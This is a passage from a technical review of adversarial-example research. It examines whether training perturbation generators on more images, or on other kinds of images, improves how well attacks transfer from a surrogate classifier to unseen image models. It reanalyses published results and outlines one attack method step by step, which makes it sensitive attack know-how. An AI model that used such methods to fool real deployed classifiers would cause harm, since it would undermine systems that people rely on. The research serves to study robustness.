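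*PGA* (2026) examines how few images an attacker needs. Its attacker has a few thousand unlabelled photographs and no ready-made surrogate, so must train both the surrogate and the generator from scratch on the same photographs. *PGA* gives the surrogate gradually harder tasks, to keep it from settling on a useless solution, and trains the generator to produce fine-grained patterns that are consistent across the image. It argues that 2,000 images still carry enough information "when explored thoroughly", and reports only a modest loss when the set is cut from 4,000 images to 2,000.

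This is encouraging for an attacker with little data, but it does not isolate the effect of the generator's training set, because the number of images also affects the surrogate. A surrogate trained on 4,000 unlabelled images is likely to have more peculiarities than one trained on all of ImageNet, and those could limit transfer however many images the generator is trained on. An attacker with a strong surrogate might gain more from extra images.

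### What to expect if this case is right

The gains from adding images should flatten, probably early. Zhang, Xu and colleagues found such a plateau, but also large gains before it. A plateau alone would not settle the dispute, since the argument for more images also implies one.

The two sides differ more clearly over what remains at the plateau. If the surrogate is the obstacle, a sizeable model gap should persist after the image gap has almost vanished. In the toy example, the attack's aim at unseen models is 0.71 times its aim at the surrogate for every value of $N$, so transfer should rise roughly in step with success on the surrogate for new images, as in outcome 2 of the earlier table, and no faster. A narrowing model gap favours the advocates only if the success rate on the surrogate is still well below 100%. Once an attack fools the surrogate almost every time, only its success on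 other models has room to grow, and the gap will narrow for that reason alone.

Changing the surrogate or the loss should also matter more than changing the number of images. A different surrogate replaces $m$ directly, and a different loss can shift an attack's weight from $m$ towards $c$, for example by targeting features that many classifiers use. Zhao and colleagues' attack, which trains against two surrogates and penalises disagreement between them, had the best average success of the generator attacks in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. This case would be wrong if, with everything else held fixed, ten times as many images improved transfer as much as a better surrogate or loss did.

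## What happens when only the number of training images changes

Few papers come close to changing only the number of images. The most useful experiment is in Mopuri and colleagues' paper on NAG, the network that turns ten random numbers into a universal perturbation. They trained it against ResNet-152 on five sets of ImageNet photographs, each balanced across classes. They measured the fooling rate on ResNet-152 and on three unseen models, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, with a perturbation budget of 10.

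The paper gives the two fooling rates in the table below. The other columns follow from them by arithmetic.

| Training images | Surrogate | Unseen models (average) | Model gap (points) | Unseen ÷ surrogate | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 61.54% | 39.46% | 22.1 | 0.64 | 2.5 |
| 2,000 | 73.19% | 45.12% | 28.1 | 0.62 | 3.3 |
| 4,000 | 78.18% | 51.87% | 26.3 | 0.66 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 87.24% | 62.94% | 24.3 | 0.72 | 4.0 |
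| 50,000 | 91.16% | 67.45% | 23.7 | 0.74 | 5.0 |

### A large gain that slows after 10,000 images

Transfer rose by 28 points as the training set grew from 1,000 images to 50,000. The increase from 1,000 to 10,000 added 23.5 points, and the increase from 10,000 to 50,000 added only 4.5.

The number of images can matter more than the choice of surrogate. In their main experiments, Mopuri and colleagues trained on 10,000 images against seven surrogates, four of which were not among the size comparison's test models (GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-50). Of those four, VGG-F, a small older network, produced the weakest attacks on the test models, averaging 56.7%, and VGG-16 produced the strongest, averaging 67.3%. Choosing the better surrogate therefore added about 11 points, which is less than half the gain from the tenfold increase in images but more than the gain from the fivefold increase after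 that.

Results differed widely across the three unseen models. With 10,000 training images, the ResNet-152 patterns fooled ResNet-50, a smaller network of the same design, on 73.3% of images. They fooled GoogLeNet on 62.3% and VGG-19 on 53.2%, so the model gap ranged from 14 to 34 points. The paper gives only the three-model average for other training-set sizes, so we can't tell whether extra images helped against unfamiliar designs or mostly against ResNet-50.

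The size comparison also has no error bars. Individual patterns from the 10,000-image generator varied with standard deviations of 1.4 to 4.2 points on these three models. Averaging over ten patterns, as in the main experiments, removes much of that variation. A change of a point or two in the model gap still means little, but a 28-point rise is much larger than this variation. Another reason for caution is that Hayes and Danezis (2017) report in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* that they could not obtain NAG's source code at the time and failed to replicate its results. Mopuri and colleagues have since released the code.

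### Did the attack become less tied to its surrogate?

The model gap was 22.1 points at 1,000 images and 23.7 at 50,000, so by this measure the extra images did not make the attack less dependent on ResNet-152. The fooling rate rose by 29.6 points on the surrogate and 28.0 points on the unseen models. This resembles outcome 2 of the invented example, where a larger training set improves transfer only by making the attack work on more new images.

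The ratio of the two success rates gives more support than the difference between them to the claim that training on more images improves transfer. With 1,000 images, the attack was 64% as successful on unseen models as on the surrogate, and with 50,000 it was 74% as successful. Both rates rose by similar amounts, which moves their ratio closer to one but barely changes their difference.

The change in the gap also depends on the starting point. From 2,000 images, instead of 1,000, to the largest set, the gap narrows by 4.4 points, because transfer rises by 22.3 points and success on the surrogate by only 18.0. Some of that narrowing happened while the surrogate's rate was still between 73% and 78%, well short of its maximum. That part is the best evidence in the table for the advocates' stronger claim, although it comes from a single run at each size.

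The ratio also depends on the fooling rate used as the baseline, since plain noise changes some labels too, as *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* found. Suppose, for illustration, that noise would fool every model here on 20% of images. Once 20 percentage points are subtracted from both rates, the ratio rises from 0.47 to 0.67, a steeper climb than before, while the gap stays the same.

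The 100% ceiling on fooling rates can narrow the gap by itself, and it also raises the ratio. If the attacker kept the 1,000-image pattern and only increased the perturbation budget, a tiny budget would fool hardly any images on any model, and an enormous one would fool nearly all of them on every model. As the budget grew, the gap would widen and then close, and the ratio would end near one, even though the pattern would be no more general than before. NAG's model gap follows a similar course, rising from 22 points to 28 and then falling to 24.

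Odds, the number of images an attack fools for each one it fails to fool, have no upper limit. As the training set grew, the odds rose from 1.6 to 10.3 on the surrogate (a factor of 6.4) and from 0.65 to 2.07 on the unseen models (a factor of 3.2). The odds ratio in the table, which is the surrogate's odds divided by the unseen models' odds, doubled from 2.5 to 5.0. By this measure, the attack became more specialised to its surrogate.

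The gap barely changed in percentage points, shrank as a ratio and grew in odds. No single scale is the correct one, since each assumes something different about how hard the remaining images are to fool. A matched comparison would help more. It would weaken the 50,000-image patterns, say by reducing their budget, until they fooled the surrogate on only 61.5% of images, and then check whether they still transferred better than the 1,000-image patterns. Mopuri and colleagues did not do this, so although their table is good evidence that a bigger training set can improve transfer, it does little to show that the improvement comes from making the attack depend less on its surrogate.

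An extrapolation gives some idea of what is left to gain. If the shortfall shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$ beyond 10,000 images, the two largest sets imply

$$C(N) \approx 71.1 - \frac{816}{\sqrt{N}}, \qquad B(N) \approx 94.3 - \frac{709}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $B$ is the percentage fooled on the surrogate and $C$ the percentage fooled on unseen models. All 1.28 million ImageNet training images would then bring transfer to about 70%, three points above the result with 50,000, and the model gap would settle near 23 points. Two data points will fit any curve with two constants, so this is only a rough guide. The formula also fails for the smaller sets: it gives 58% transfer at 4,000 images, where the actual figure was 52%.

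### How soon the image gap closes

NAG's paper does not report success rates on the training images, so its image gap is unknown. Since no rate can exceed 100%, the gap was at most 38.5 points with 1,000 training images and 8.8 points with 50,000. Other experiments measured the image gap better, but most of them did not test unseen models.

Hayes and Danezis trained a similar network, which turns 100 random numbers into a universal perturbation, on subsets of CIFAR-10 with ResNet-101 as the surrogate. With 50 training images, five from each class, the perturbations raised the surrogate's error rate on validation images from about 6% to only 17.1%. With 10,000 images the error rate was 80.2%, and with all 50,000 it was 85.1%. The last increase, 4.9 points, is close to the 3.9 that NAG gained on its surrogate between the same two sizes.

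The paper instead concludes from these numbers that the amount of data "does not significantly impact" the network's ability to learn perturbations. That fairly describes the top of the curve, but it can't be right for a range over which the success rate more than quadrupled.

The full training set left almost no image gap. The patterns made for ResNet-101 succeeded on 83.2% of CIFAR-10 training images and 85.1% of validation images. On ImageNet, with 40,000 training images and three surrogates, the image gap was between 0.2 and 0.8 points. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also found a small image gap without using a generator.

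A model gap remained even with the full CIFAR-10 training set. Hayes and Danezis tested the ResNet-101 patterns on two unseen models and got 68.1% on DenseNet and 51.4% on VGG-19, which are 17 and 34 points lower than on ResNet-101. Part of the larger gap is due to VGG-19 being harder to fool, since even patterns made for it reached only 66.6%. That leaves a 15-point difference between patterns made for VGG-19 and patterns made for another network. Overfitting to the training images had already disappeared at this size, so more images of the same kind could not remove the difference by reducing overfitting.

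When the training set is very small, a few extra images can make a big difference. In *Semantic Router*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked models that take in a picture and answer in text. They optimised one fixed border, six pixels wide, to make the model give one chosen response to pictures of one kind and another to pictures of a second kind. On the model Llava, a border trained on ten images had 100% success on those images and 10% on new ones. With 50 training images, success was 96% and 95%, so the image gap fell from 90 points to one. The test set was tiny, and on the other two models success changed less regularly with the number of images. Each border was tested only on the model it was made for, and its pixels could change without limit, so the results concern only the image gap.

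The number of images needed seems to depend on how complex the perturbation's task is. When the same kind of border had to produce five different responses on Llava instead of two, training on 50 images gave 97% success in training and 63% on new pictures. Making a separate perturbation for every image is more complex than using a fixed pattern, so a generator that does this may also need more images before its image gap closes.

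One experiment with few images did measure transfer, though it used neither a generator nor gradients. In *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) built a striped universal pattern, DUAttack, by querying VGG-16 and looking only at the labels it returned. They used 32, 64, 128 and 256 images, and the fooling rate generally rose with the number of images on both VGG-16 and the unseen ResNet-50. With 32 images, the pattern fooled VGG-16 on more than half of 10,000 new pictures and ResNet-50 on more than 30%. In their other experiments, which used 500 images, the rates were 77.4% on VGG-16 and 43.1% on ResNet-50. These rates are not directly comparable with NAG's because DUAttack limited the overall size of the perturbation, to the equivalent of an average change of about 10 per pixel value.

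### More images usually mean more training

A generator's weights change once for each batch of images, and researchers usually set the length of training in epochs, which are complete passes through the training set. If the number of epochs stays the same, a set with fifty times as many images gives the generator fifty times as many updates:

$$\text{updates} = \text{epochs} \times \frac{\text{training images}}{\text{batch size}}$$

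A larger set could then win because the generator had longer to learn, with no contribution from the variety of the images.

This may explain much of NAG's curve. Mopuri and colleagues used batches of 32 for ResNet-152. They trained for at most 100 epochs and stopped at the best performance on 1,000 held-out images. With their usual 10,000 training images, generators levelled off after 60 to 70 epochs, or about 20,000 updates. If the same settings applied to the size comparison, the 1,000-image generator could have had at most 3,100 updates, the 2,000-image generator 6,300 and the 4,000-image generator 12,500. All three would have stopped well before 20,000 updates, while the 50,000-image generator could have had up to 156,000.

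The shape of the curve fits this explanation. The gain in transfer grew from 5.7 points for the first doubling of the training set to 6.8 for the second. It averaged 8.4 points per doubling between 4,000 and 10,000 images, then dropped to 1.9 at about the size where updates stopped being scarce. If averaging over images were the only cause and the shortfall shrank as $1/\sqrt{N}$, each doubling should have added about 0.7 times as much as the one before it. But success rates don't respond to perturbations in a simple way, so the same shape could have other causes.

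The missing measurement of success on the training images would help distinguish memorisation from unfinished learning. If the 1,000-image generator fooled ResNet-152 on 95% of its training images but only 61.5% of new ones, it had memorised the training images, and more updates would not have helped. If the rate was about 62% on both, it had not finished learning. Checking against held-out images guards against training for too long, but it can't make up for an epoch limit that ends training too soon.

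The same problem is worse in the experiment by Hayes and Danezis, who trained on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs in batches of 128. Their smallest set, 50 images, fits in a single batch, so it would have given 500 updates in total, against more than 195,000 for the full set. They saw no significant change in the error rate when they varied the batch size from 16 to 128. At a fixed number of epochs, batches of 16 give eight times as many updates as batches of 128, so this result suggests that extra updates add little once there are plenty, but it doesn't show that 500 are enough. DUAttack has a similar confound, since it also updates its pattern once per batch.

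Training length can affect transfer even when the images stay the same. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* trained a generator on paintings, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. After one epoch, its attacks transferred well to classifiers trained on adversarial examples, but by the tenth epoch they were better suited to ordinary classifiers. An experiment that trains longer when it uses more images could therefore find a gain or a loss in transfer, depending on which unseen models it tests.

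The natural remedy is to give every generator the same number of updates, so that one trained on a small set sees each image more often. The comparison should allow any memorisation this repetition may cause, because a larger training set is supposed to prevent that harm. A more thorough version would train every generator until its success on held-out images stopped improving, however many epochs that took.

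### Half the images, the same number of updates

*PGA* is the one recent paper on image-reading generators that controls for the number of updates. When it cut its training set from 4,000 ImageNet images to 2,000, it doubled the epochs for every method, which kept the total number of updates the same. It also ran four earlier generators under the same conditions: CDA (from *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*), GAPF, BIA and FACL.

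The table gives the attacks' average success at a budget of 16 on nine convolutional networks and on five models of other designs, mostly vision transformers. The results with 4,000 images come from *PGA*'s main experiments.

| Generator | Convolutional, 4,000 images | Convolutional, 2,000 images | Change | Other designs, 4,000 images | Other designs, 2,000 images | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
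| PGA | 71.4% | 67.6% | −3.8 | 47.5% | 42.5% | −5.0 |
| GAPF | 56.4% | 54.3% | −2.1 | 32.8% | 30.6% | −2.2 |
| FACL | 54.4% | 52.3% | −2.1 | 33.1% | 29.7% | −3.4 |
| BIA | 54.2% | 52.7% | −1.4 | 33.0% | 30.0% | −3.0 |
| CDA | 44.2% | 46.6% | +2.4 | 27.7% | 27.8% | +0.2 |

Four of the five generators did worse with fewer images, by 1.4 to 5.0 points, and the fifth, CDA, did slightly better. If CDA's improvement was chance, chance can move these averages by about as much as halving the data did for GAPF, FACL and BIA. CDA's two-point gain on convolutional networks is no reason to think it works better with less training data.

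NAG gained 6.8 points of transfer when its training set doubled from 2,000 to 4,000 images, but its maximum number of updates doubled too. If some of that gain came from the extra updates, we would expect the smaller differences seen here. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two experiments differ in almost everything else, including the budget, the unseen models and the type of generator.

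The surrogate remains a confound because it was trained on the same photographs as the generator. *Adversarial Pixel Restoration as a Pretext Task for Transferable Perturbations* (2022), which addresses the same shortage of data, argues that transfer depends on how well the surrogate generalises. It adds that networks easily memorise small datasets even with strong augmentation, and proposes training surrogates to restore altered images, partly to prevent this.

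*PGA*'s results show how much the surrogate matters. With 4,000 images and BIA as the generator throughout, three standard ways of training a surrogate without labels gave between 51.8% and 54.2% on the convolutional networks, while PGA's own method gave 65.4%. That is 11 points above the best standard method with no new images, and several times the loss from halving the set. A somewhat worse surrogate could easily account for all of that loss.

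A surrogate trained on fewer images is probably worse, and if so, the generator's smaller training set accounts for less than the full drop in the table. Training the surrogate on all 4,000 images and the generator on only 2,000 of them, and then the reverse, would separate the two effects. *PGA* reports neither combination. It does report results with 4,000 paintings or flower photographs, but those change the kind of image, not the number.

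### How far the results apply to generators that read the image

Most of the evidence on training-set size concerns universal perturbations. A generator that takes the image as input has more ways to overfit a small set, so extra images might help it more than they helped NAG. But it can also keep image-specific features that transfer, so it may need less averaging across images. We can't tell from NAG's curve which effect is stronger.

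The two kinds of attack become more alike when the training set is large compared with the number of adjustable weights. In *Regional Homogeneity*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2019) trained the small gradient-reshaping layer mentioned earlier on 5,000 images or more so that it would *underfit*, meaning that it would be too simple to respond to differences between the images. The layer divides each image into regions and has only twelve weights plus two for each region. It produced a nearly fixed pattern, which transferred well to hardened classifiers. NAG is probably a good guide for an attack with so few weights. Ordinary generators have far more weights and may still respond to individual images at training-set sizes where this layer no longer did.

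If transfer depends on the balance between images and weights, removing weights should help in the same way as adding images. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) found some support for this in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*. They took the generator of Poursaeed and colleagues, fed it noise instead of images, and built a second version with almost 50% fewer weights. They trained both versions against classifiers that recognise a single class. When the noise varied, the smaller generator reduced the accuracy of unseen models by 20.5 points, compared with 13.9 for the original. When the noise was fixed, the reductions were 14.3 and 10.7 points. The smaller version also had twice as many of one type of layer, so its size may not be the only reason it did better.

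Few papers compare training-set sizes for generators that take an image as input. Among papers from 2025 and 2026, *PGA* seems to come closest by halving its training set, but it covers only two sizes, both small. There appears to be no published equivalent of NAG's table for these generators with a fixed surrogate, let alone one that also keeps the number of updates equal. The claim that such generators transfer well *because* they learn from a very large dataset has therefore had little direct testing.

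Another problem with existing tests is that the unseen model has usually trained on the same dataset as the surrogate, with the same classes. Jalwana and colleagues find that this overlap inflates transfer scores. In NAG's experiment, the generator, the surrogate and all three unseen models had trained on ImageNet. Adding ImageNet images may have helped partly because every model had learned from similar images. The same 49,000 extra images might help less against a target trained on other data.

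## The kind of images compared with their number

A million photographs are usually more varied than a thousand, and they may also look more like the target model's training images. Either difference could explain some of the benefit that advocates attribute to the number of images. Several papers have changed the kind of image used to train the generator, sometimes together with the number, and their results show a less clear pattern than NAG's curve.

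### Comics, paintings and photographs

*Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* set out to show that attacks learned on one kind of picture work on another, but its training sets also differed in size, so its results bear on the effect of size too. It trained the same generator, with the same loss, on about 50,000 comics images, 80,000 paintings or 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, and tested every version on ImageNet photographs. The table shows fooling rates on unseen models. The hardened Inception-v3 was trained partly on adversarial examples.

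| Surrogate | Unseen model | Budget | Comics | Paintings | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | 16 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.5% |
| Inception-v3 | Hardened Inception-v3 | 16 | 39.3% | 69.3% | 55.4% |
| ResNet-152 | VGG-16 | 10 | 88.9% | 87.0% | 95.4% |
| VGG-16 | ResNet-152 | 10 | 58.2% | 47.9% | 52.6% |
| VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | 10 | 42.6% | 41.0% | 53.0% |

ImageNet wins only two rows, even though it is the largest training set and its images also match the test images. Either advantage could explain those wins. The losses are more informative, because ImageNet had both advantages in those rows too, which suggests that size is not what matters most.

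The results on Inception-ResNet-v2 are so close to 100% that they hardly distinguish the training sets. The ImageNet generator trails by only 23 of the 1,000 test images. Still, 50,000 comics were clearly enough for this target.

On the hardened model, training on paintings beat training on comics by 30 points. The order was the same on two other hardened models and in a repeat of the test on 5,000 images. The extra 30,000 pictures are unlikely to explain a gap this large, since NAG gained less than five points when it went from 10,000 images to 50,000. The kind of picture seems to matter a good deal for attacks on hardened models, though nobody has tested which property of the paintings helps.

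Length of training may also explain the 14-point lead of paintings over ImageNet. The comics and paintings generators trained for ten epochs against ordinary targets, but training against hardened targets stopped early because longer training weakens transfer to them. The code page, *Pytorch Implementation of "Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations"*, has an example command that loads an ImageNet generator with the epoch set to 0. Programmers usually count from zero, so the ImageNet generators may have trained for only one epoch.

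Even one pass through ImageNet takes as many updates as fifteen passes through the paintings, so the ImageNet generator may have trained for too long to do well against hardened models. For ordinary targets, if it made only one pass, it saw 24 times as many different pictures as the comics generator but made only 2.4 times as many updates.

The last two rows suggest that chance also affects the results. VGG-16 and VGG-19 are nearly the same network, yet replacing one with the other as the surrogate cut the comics generator's success on ResNet-152 from 58.2% to 42.6%, while the ImageNet generator's success barely changed. The paper gives one figure for each combination, with no repeat runs. A ten-point difference between training sets could easily come from the choice of surrogate or from variation between runs.

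### Paintings in targeted attacks

Naseer and colleagues made a closer comparison using TTP, their 2021 generator for targeted attacks. Its loss pulls altered images towards the surrogate's features for the target class. They trained it on either paintings or 50,000 random ImageNet photographs, with a budget of 16. The figures below are targeted success rates averaged over ten target classes, with paintings before the slash and photographs after it.

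| Surrogate | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | Wide ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | (surrogate) | 45.5 / 45.8 | 42.9 / 45.9 | 26.7 / 27.2 | 31.0 / 32.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | 57.9 / 58.9 | (surrogate) | 71.4 / 68.7 | 55.6 / 57.1 | 53.5 / 56.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 73.1 / 78.2 | 84.8 / 81.6 | (surrogate) | 76.3 / 80.6 | 75.9 / 78.3 |

Training on photographs gave higher success rates than training on paintings in ten of the twelve comparisons, but the average lead was only 0.8 to 2.1 points, depending on the surrogate. If Naseer and colleagues used the whole collection from the 2019 experiments, they had more paintings than photographs, so the slight advantage of photographs would come from the kind of image, not the number. The choice of surrogate mattered far more. When the generator was trained on photographs, its attacks on ResNet-152 succeeded 27.2% of the time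 with VGG-19 as the surrogate and 80.6% with ResNet-50, a smaller network of the same design.

Even the paintings version used photographs, because TTP also learns from 1,300 ImageNet pictures of each target class. These stayed the same when the other training images changed. The experiment therefore shows that the pictures the generator learns to alter can come from another domain, but it didn't test this for the pictures that define the target.

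### The same number of photographs, paintings and flowers

*PGA* compares training on 4,000 ImageNet photographs, 4,000 paintings and 4,000 photographs from a collection of 102 kinds of flower. The paintings differ from the test photographs mainly in style, while the flower photographs cover a very narrow range of subjects. The table gives average success at a budget of 16 on the nine convolutional networks from *PGA*'s other experiments.

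| Generator | ImageNet photographs | Paintings | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGA | 71.4% | 62.4% | 64.4% |
| GAPF | 56.4% | 56.4% | 46.1% |
| FACL | 54.4% | 54.4% | 54.2% |
| BIA | 54.2% | 54.0% | 54.1% |
| CDA | 44.2% | 47.1% | 45.9% |

A BIA generator trained only on flowers attacked photographs of animals, vehicles and furniture as effectively as one trained on a sample of all of them. The kind of image made just as little difference to FACL. GAPF lost nothing when trained on paintings but lost ten points when trained on flowers. Against the five models of other designs, its score fell from 31.7% with paintings to 24.8% with flowers. PGA's own generator lost seven to nine points on convolutional networks when trained without ImageNet.

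*PGA* plausibly attributes GAPF's fall to overfitting, but the surrogate had trained on the same flower images, so a poor surrogate might be to blame. BIA and FACL make this less likely, because *PGA* trained the surrogates for all the older generators by the same standard method, and a surrogate ruined by training on flowers should have hurt all of them. The damage probably depends on how GAPF's training interacts with a narrow set of images. The surrogate is harder to rule out for PGA's own generator, because *PGA* trained that surrogate by a different method.

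These results can't show in general how much the kind of image matters compared with the number. GAPF lost about two points from halving the ImageNet set and ten from switching to flowers, but switching to flowers is a much more drastic change than halving the set. For BIA, halving the set made slightly more difference than changing the kind of image. We can say only that some generators need varied images and others do well without them, at least with a few thousand images.

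### Attacks trained on no real images

An attacker can also try to use no photographs at all. Lee, Song and Son (2025), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, optimised a universal perturbation directly, without a generator network, and used the unfinished perturbation to supply training images. They had noticed that a surrogate classifies different parts of such a pattern as different objects. In one example, it classified the whole pattern as a safe, but cropped regions as brain coral, a puck and a slot machine.

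Their method, PSP-UAP, repeats these steps:

1. Add random noise to the current perturbation, cut ten random regions out of the result and enlarge each to full size.
2. Rotate, rescale or shuffle these pictures at random.
3. Give more weight to the pictures whose predictions the current perturbation changes least.
4. Adjust the perturbation so that, when added to the pictures, it produces stronger activations in the surrogate's convolutional layers, and clip it to the budget.

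At a budget of 10, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the PSP-UAP pattern, which was trained without real images, fooled four unseen models on an average of 77.7% of ImageNet photographs. SGA-UAP, a universal attack that trains on real images, averaged 69.1%. SGA-UAP did better on the surrogate, with 94.0% against 85.7% for PSP-UAP. The model gap was therefore 8 points for PSP-UAP and 25 for SGA-UAP.

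PSP-UAP also transferred better from AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19, by 4 to 13 points on average, but slightly worse from GoogLeNet, at 70.1% against 71.8%. NAG, trained on 10,000 photographs with the same surrogate and budget, fooled VGG-19 on 53.2% of images, compared with 87.4% for PSP-UAP. This comparison is rough because the two papers may have used different versions of the networks.

A large collection of images is not necessary for good transfer between convolutional networks. But PSP-UAP differs from competing methods in its loss and transformations as well as its data, so the comparison doesn't show that real images are useless. PSP-UAP also still relies on photographs, because training on ImageNet gave the surrogate a great deal of information about them, and Lee and colleagues chose some settings by testing on 1,000 ImageNet images. The method also does poorly on vision transformers.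 A pattern made for one of them, DeiT3, fooled that model on only 9.5% of images.

An experiment within the paper is better evidence that content matters. Lee and colleagues trained attacks on either ten crops of the perturbation or ten samples of random noise, and the crops gave higher fooling rates. Random rotations, rescaling and shuffling improved the attacks trained on crops but weakened those trained on noise. More variety evidently helps only if the images contain something the surrogate can recognise.

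### More target classes or more pictures of each

Training on more varied targets can also let a generator aim at classes it never trained on. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) built an early generator of this kind, GAKer, in *Any Target can be Offense*. It takes a picture to alter and a picture of the target object, and uses the surrogate's features for the target, injected into the generator, to alter the first picture. They trained it on 200 target classes from ImageNet, with 325 pictures of each, and tested it on the other 800.

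GAKer, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16, made the surrogate predict the chosen class for 96.6% of images when GAKer had trained on that class and 41.7% when the class was new. On VGG-19, an unseen model, the rates were 82.2% and 26.0%. An earlier generator that took class labels instead of target pictures scored almost zero on new classes.

Sun and colleagues then varied the training targets. Success on new classes was low with 10 or 50 training classes and reached 49.5% on the surrogate with 500. When they kept the same 200 classes and added pictures, results improved up to 325 pictures per class, then slipped slightly as the number rose to 1,300. Adding classes thus seems to have helped more than adding pictures of the same classes.

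Sun and colleagues ranked the pictures by how easily a classifier recognised them and added the clearest first, so the larger sets also contained more blurred or obstructed objects. In a separate test with 325 pictures per class, clear pictures produced better attacks than unclear ones. The decline beyond 325 pictures per class may therefore be due to worse pictures, and the attacks might have kept improving for longer if the pictures had been chosen at random.

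They also found that choosing target classes that differ strongly from one another raised success on the unseen ResNet-152 by 16.5 points over a random choice. That test used the classes the generator had trained on, and very distinct classes may simply be easier to hit. *Generative attack in complex real-world scenarios* (2026) selects images for easier tasks first and harder ones later in training, and credits this with making the perturbations generalise better.

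### When the attacker uses the target's own training data

In most of these tests, as in NAG's, the surrogate and the unseen model were both trained on ImageNet. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) warned in *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack Transferability* that this could lead to "overly optimistic transfer results". To avoid this, they built two 15-class datasets from ImageNet that shared ten class names but no images. A broad class such as "dog" could contain different breeds in each dataset.

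Jalwana and colleagues measured the effect for universal perturbations in 2025. They collected about two million pictures from services such as Flickr and Google, using ImageNet's class names as search terms. They used part of this collection to train surrogates on 2, 14 or 25 classes, with about 1,000 pictures per class. They then trained generators against groups of these surrogates and tested the attacks on standard ImageNet networks. They also ran the test with ImageNet models as surrogates and the models trained on collected pictures as targets, and with ImageNet models as both. The table shows the drop in the targets' accuracy in percentage points, using the 25-class versions of the models trained on collected pictures.

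| Surrogates | Surrogates trained on collected pictures, ImageNet targets | ImageNet surrogates, targets trained on collected pictures | ImageNet on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 53.9 | 27.3 | 57.8 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, VGG-11, VGG-16 | 57.1 | 59.3 | 67.5 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 71.9 |

Attacks were strongest in every row when the surrogate and target models were both trained on ImageNet. Their advantage over attacks using surrogates trained on the collected pictures was 4 to 14 points. Some of that advantage must come from the number of classes, since the ImageNet surrogates had 1,000 classes and the others only 25. With the three-surrogate group, going from 2 classes to 25 raised the accuracy drop from 33.6 to 53.9 points without any ImageNet data. The reversed test avoids weak surrogates but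 has a similar problem, because Jalwana and colleagues found that classifiers with fewer classes are harder to fool. Shared data probably does inflate transfer, but by an uncertain amount.

It is also unclear whether the overlap matters through the generator's images or through the surrogate, though the comics and paintings experiments suggest that the surrogate matters more. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* also trained generators against ChexNet, a DenseNet-121 that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays. At a perturbation budget of 10, these attacks fooled three ImageNet networks on an average of 38.0% of photographs after training on comics, 35.9% after paintings and 27.8% after 10,000 X-rays, compared with 19.6% for plain noise. Training on X-rays worked worst of the three even though ChexNet was itself trained on X-rays, perhaps because they have little texture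 or because there were fewer of them.

Generators trained on the same comics, with the same budget, fooled VGG-19 on 88.8% of photographs when the surrogate was a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, but on only 48.5% when it was ChexNet. The two surrogates differ in design as well as training data, so the 40-point difference may not be due to data overlap alone. The ResNet-152 result does show that a generator trained on images quite unlike the target's can still transfer well if its surrogate is close enough to the target.

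## Loss functions, training length and overfitting to the surrogate model

A generator can remain badly overfitted to its surrogate even with plenty of training images. Naseer and colleagues compared their generator, TTP, with two older ones of the same architecture: GAP, the generator by Poursaeed and colleagues that takes an image as input, and CDA, from *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*. With VGG-19 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16, all three made the surrogate predict the chosen class for about 98% of new images. On DenseNet-121, the rates were 16.19% for GAP, 16.26% for CDA and 45.77% for TTP.

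The table gives targeted success rates for three surrogates, with the unseen-model columns averaged over four models each.

| Surrogate | On the surrogate (range of all three) | GAP, unseen | CDA, unseen | TTP, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 98.2–98.5% | 11.4% | 11.6% | 37.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 97.2–97.6% | 40.2% | 46.8% | 60.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 96.3–97.0% | 64.2% | 69.4% | 79.7% |

With VGG-19 as the surrogate, GAP's model gap was 87 points and TTP's was 61. With ResNet-50, the gaps were 33 and 17 points. Within each row, the three generators do almost equally well on the surrogate, so differences in attack strength on the surrogate can't explain TTP's smaller gap.

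TTP trained on the 50,000 photographs and the target-class pictures described earlier. Naseer and colleagues used the original default settings or code for GAP and CDA, and they do not list the training images. The number of images doesn't explain TTP's lead unless the older generators had far fewer than TTP, which seems unlikely because CDA's own ImageNet version trained on the full set. The loss function is the obvious alternative explanation, but TTP also smooths its perturbations and trains on altered copies of its images.

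### Three losses

Let $a_k$ be the score that the surrogate gives class $k$ on the clean image, and $a'_k$ its score on the altered image. The surrogate turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p'_k = \frac{e^{a'_k}}{\sum_j e^{a'_j}}$$

The cross-entropy loss is $-\log p'_y$, where $y$ is the true class. An attacker who will accept any wrong answer maximises it, and one who wants a particular class $t$ minimises $-\log p'_t$. GAP uses the logarithm of this loss, which rescales the gradient for an image without changing its direction.

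CDA's relativistic cross-entropy looks at how far the scores have moved from their values on the clean image:

$$-\log r_y, \qquad r_y = \frac{e^{a'_y - a_y}}{\sum_k e^{a'_k - a_k}}$$

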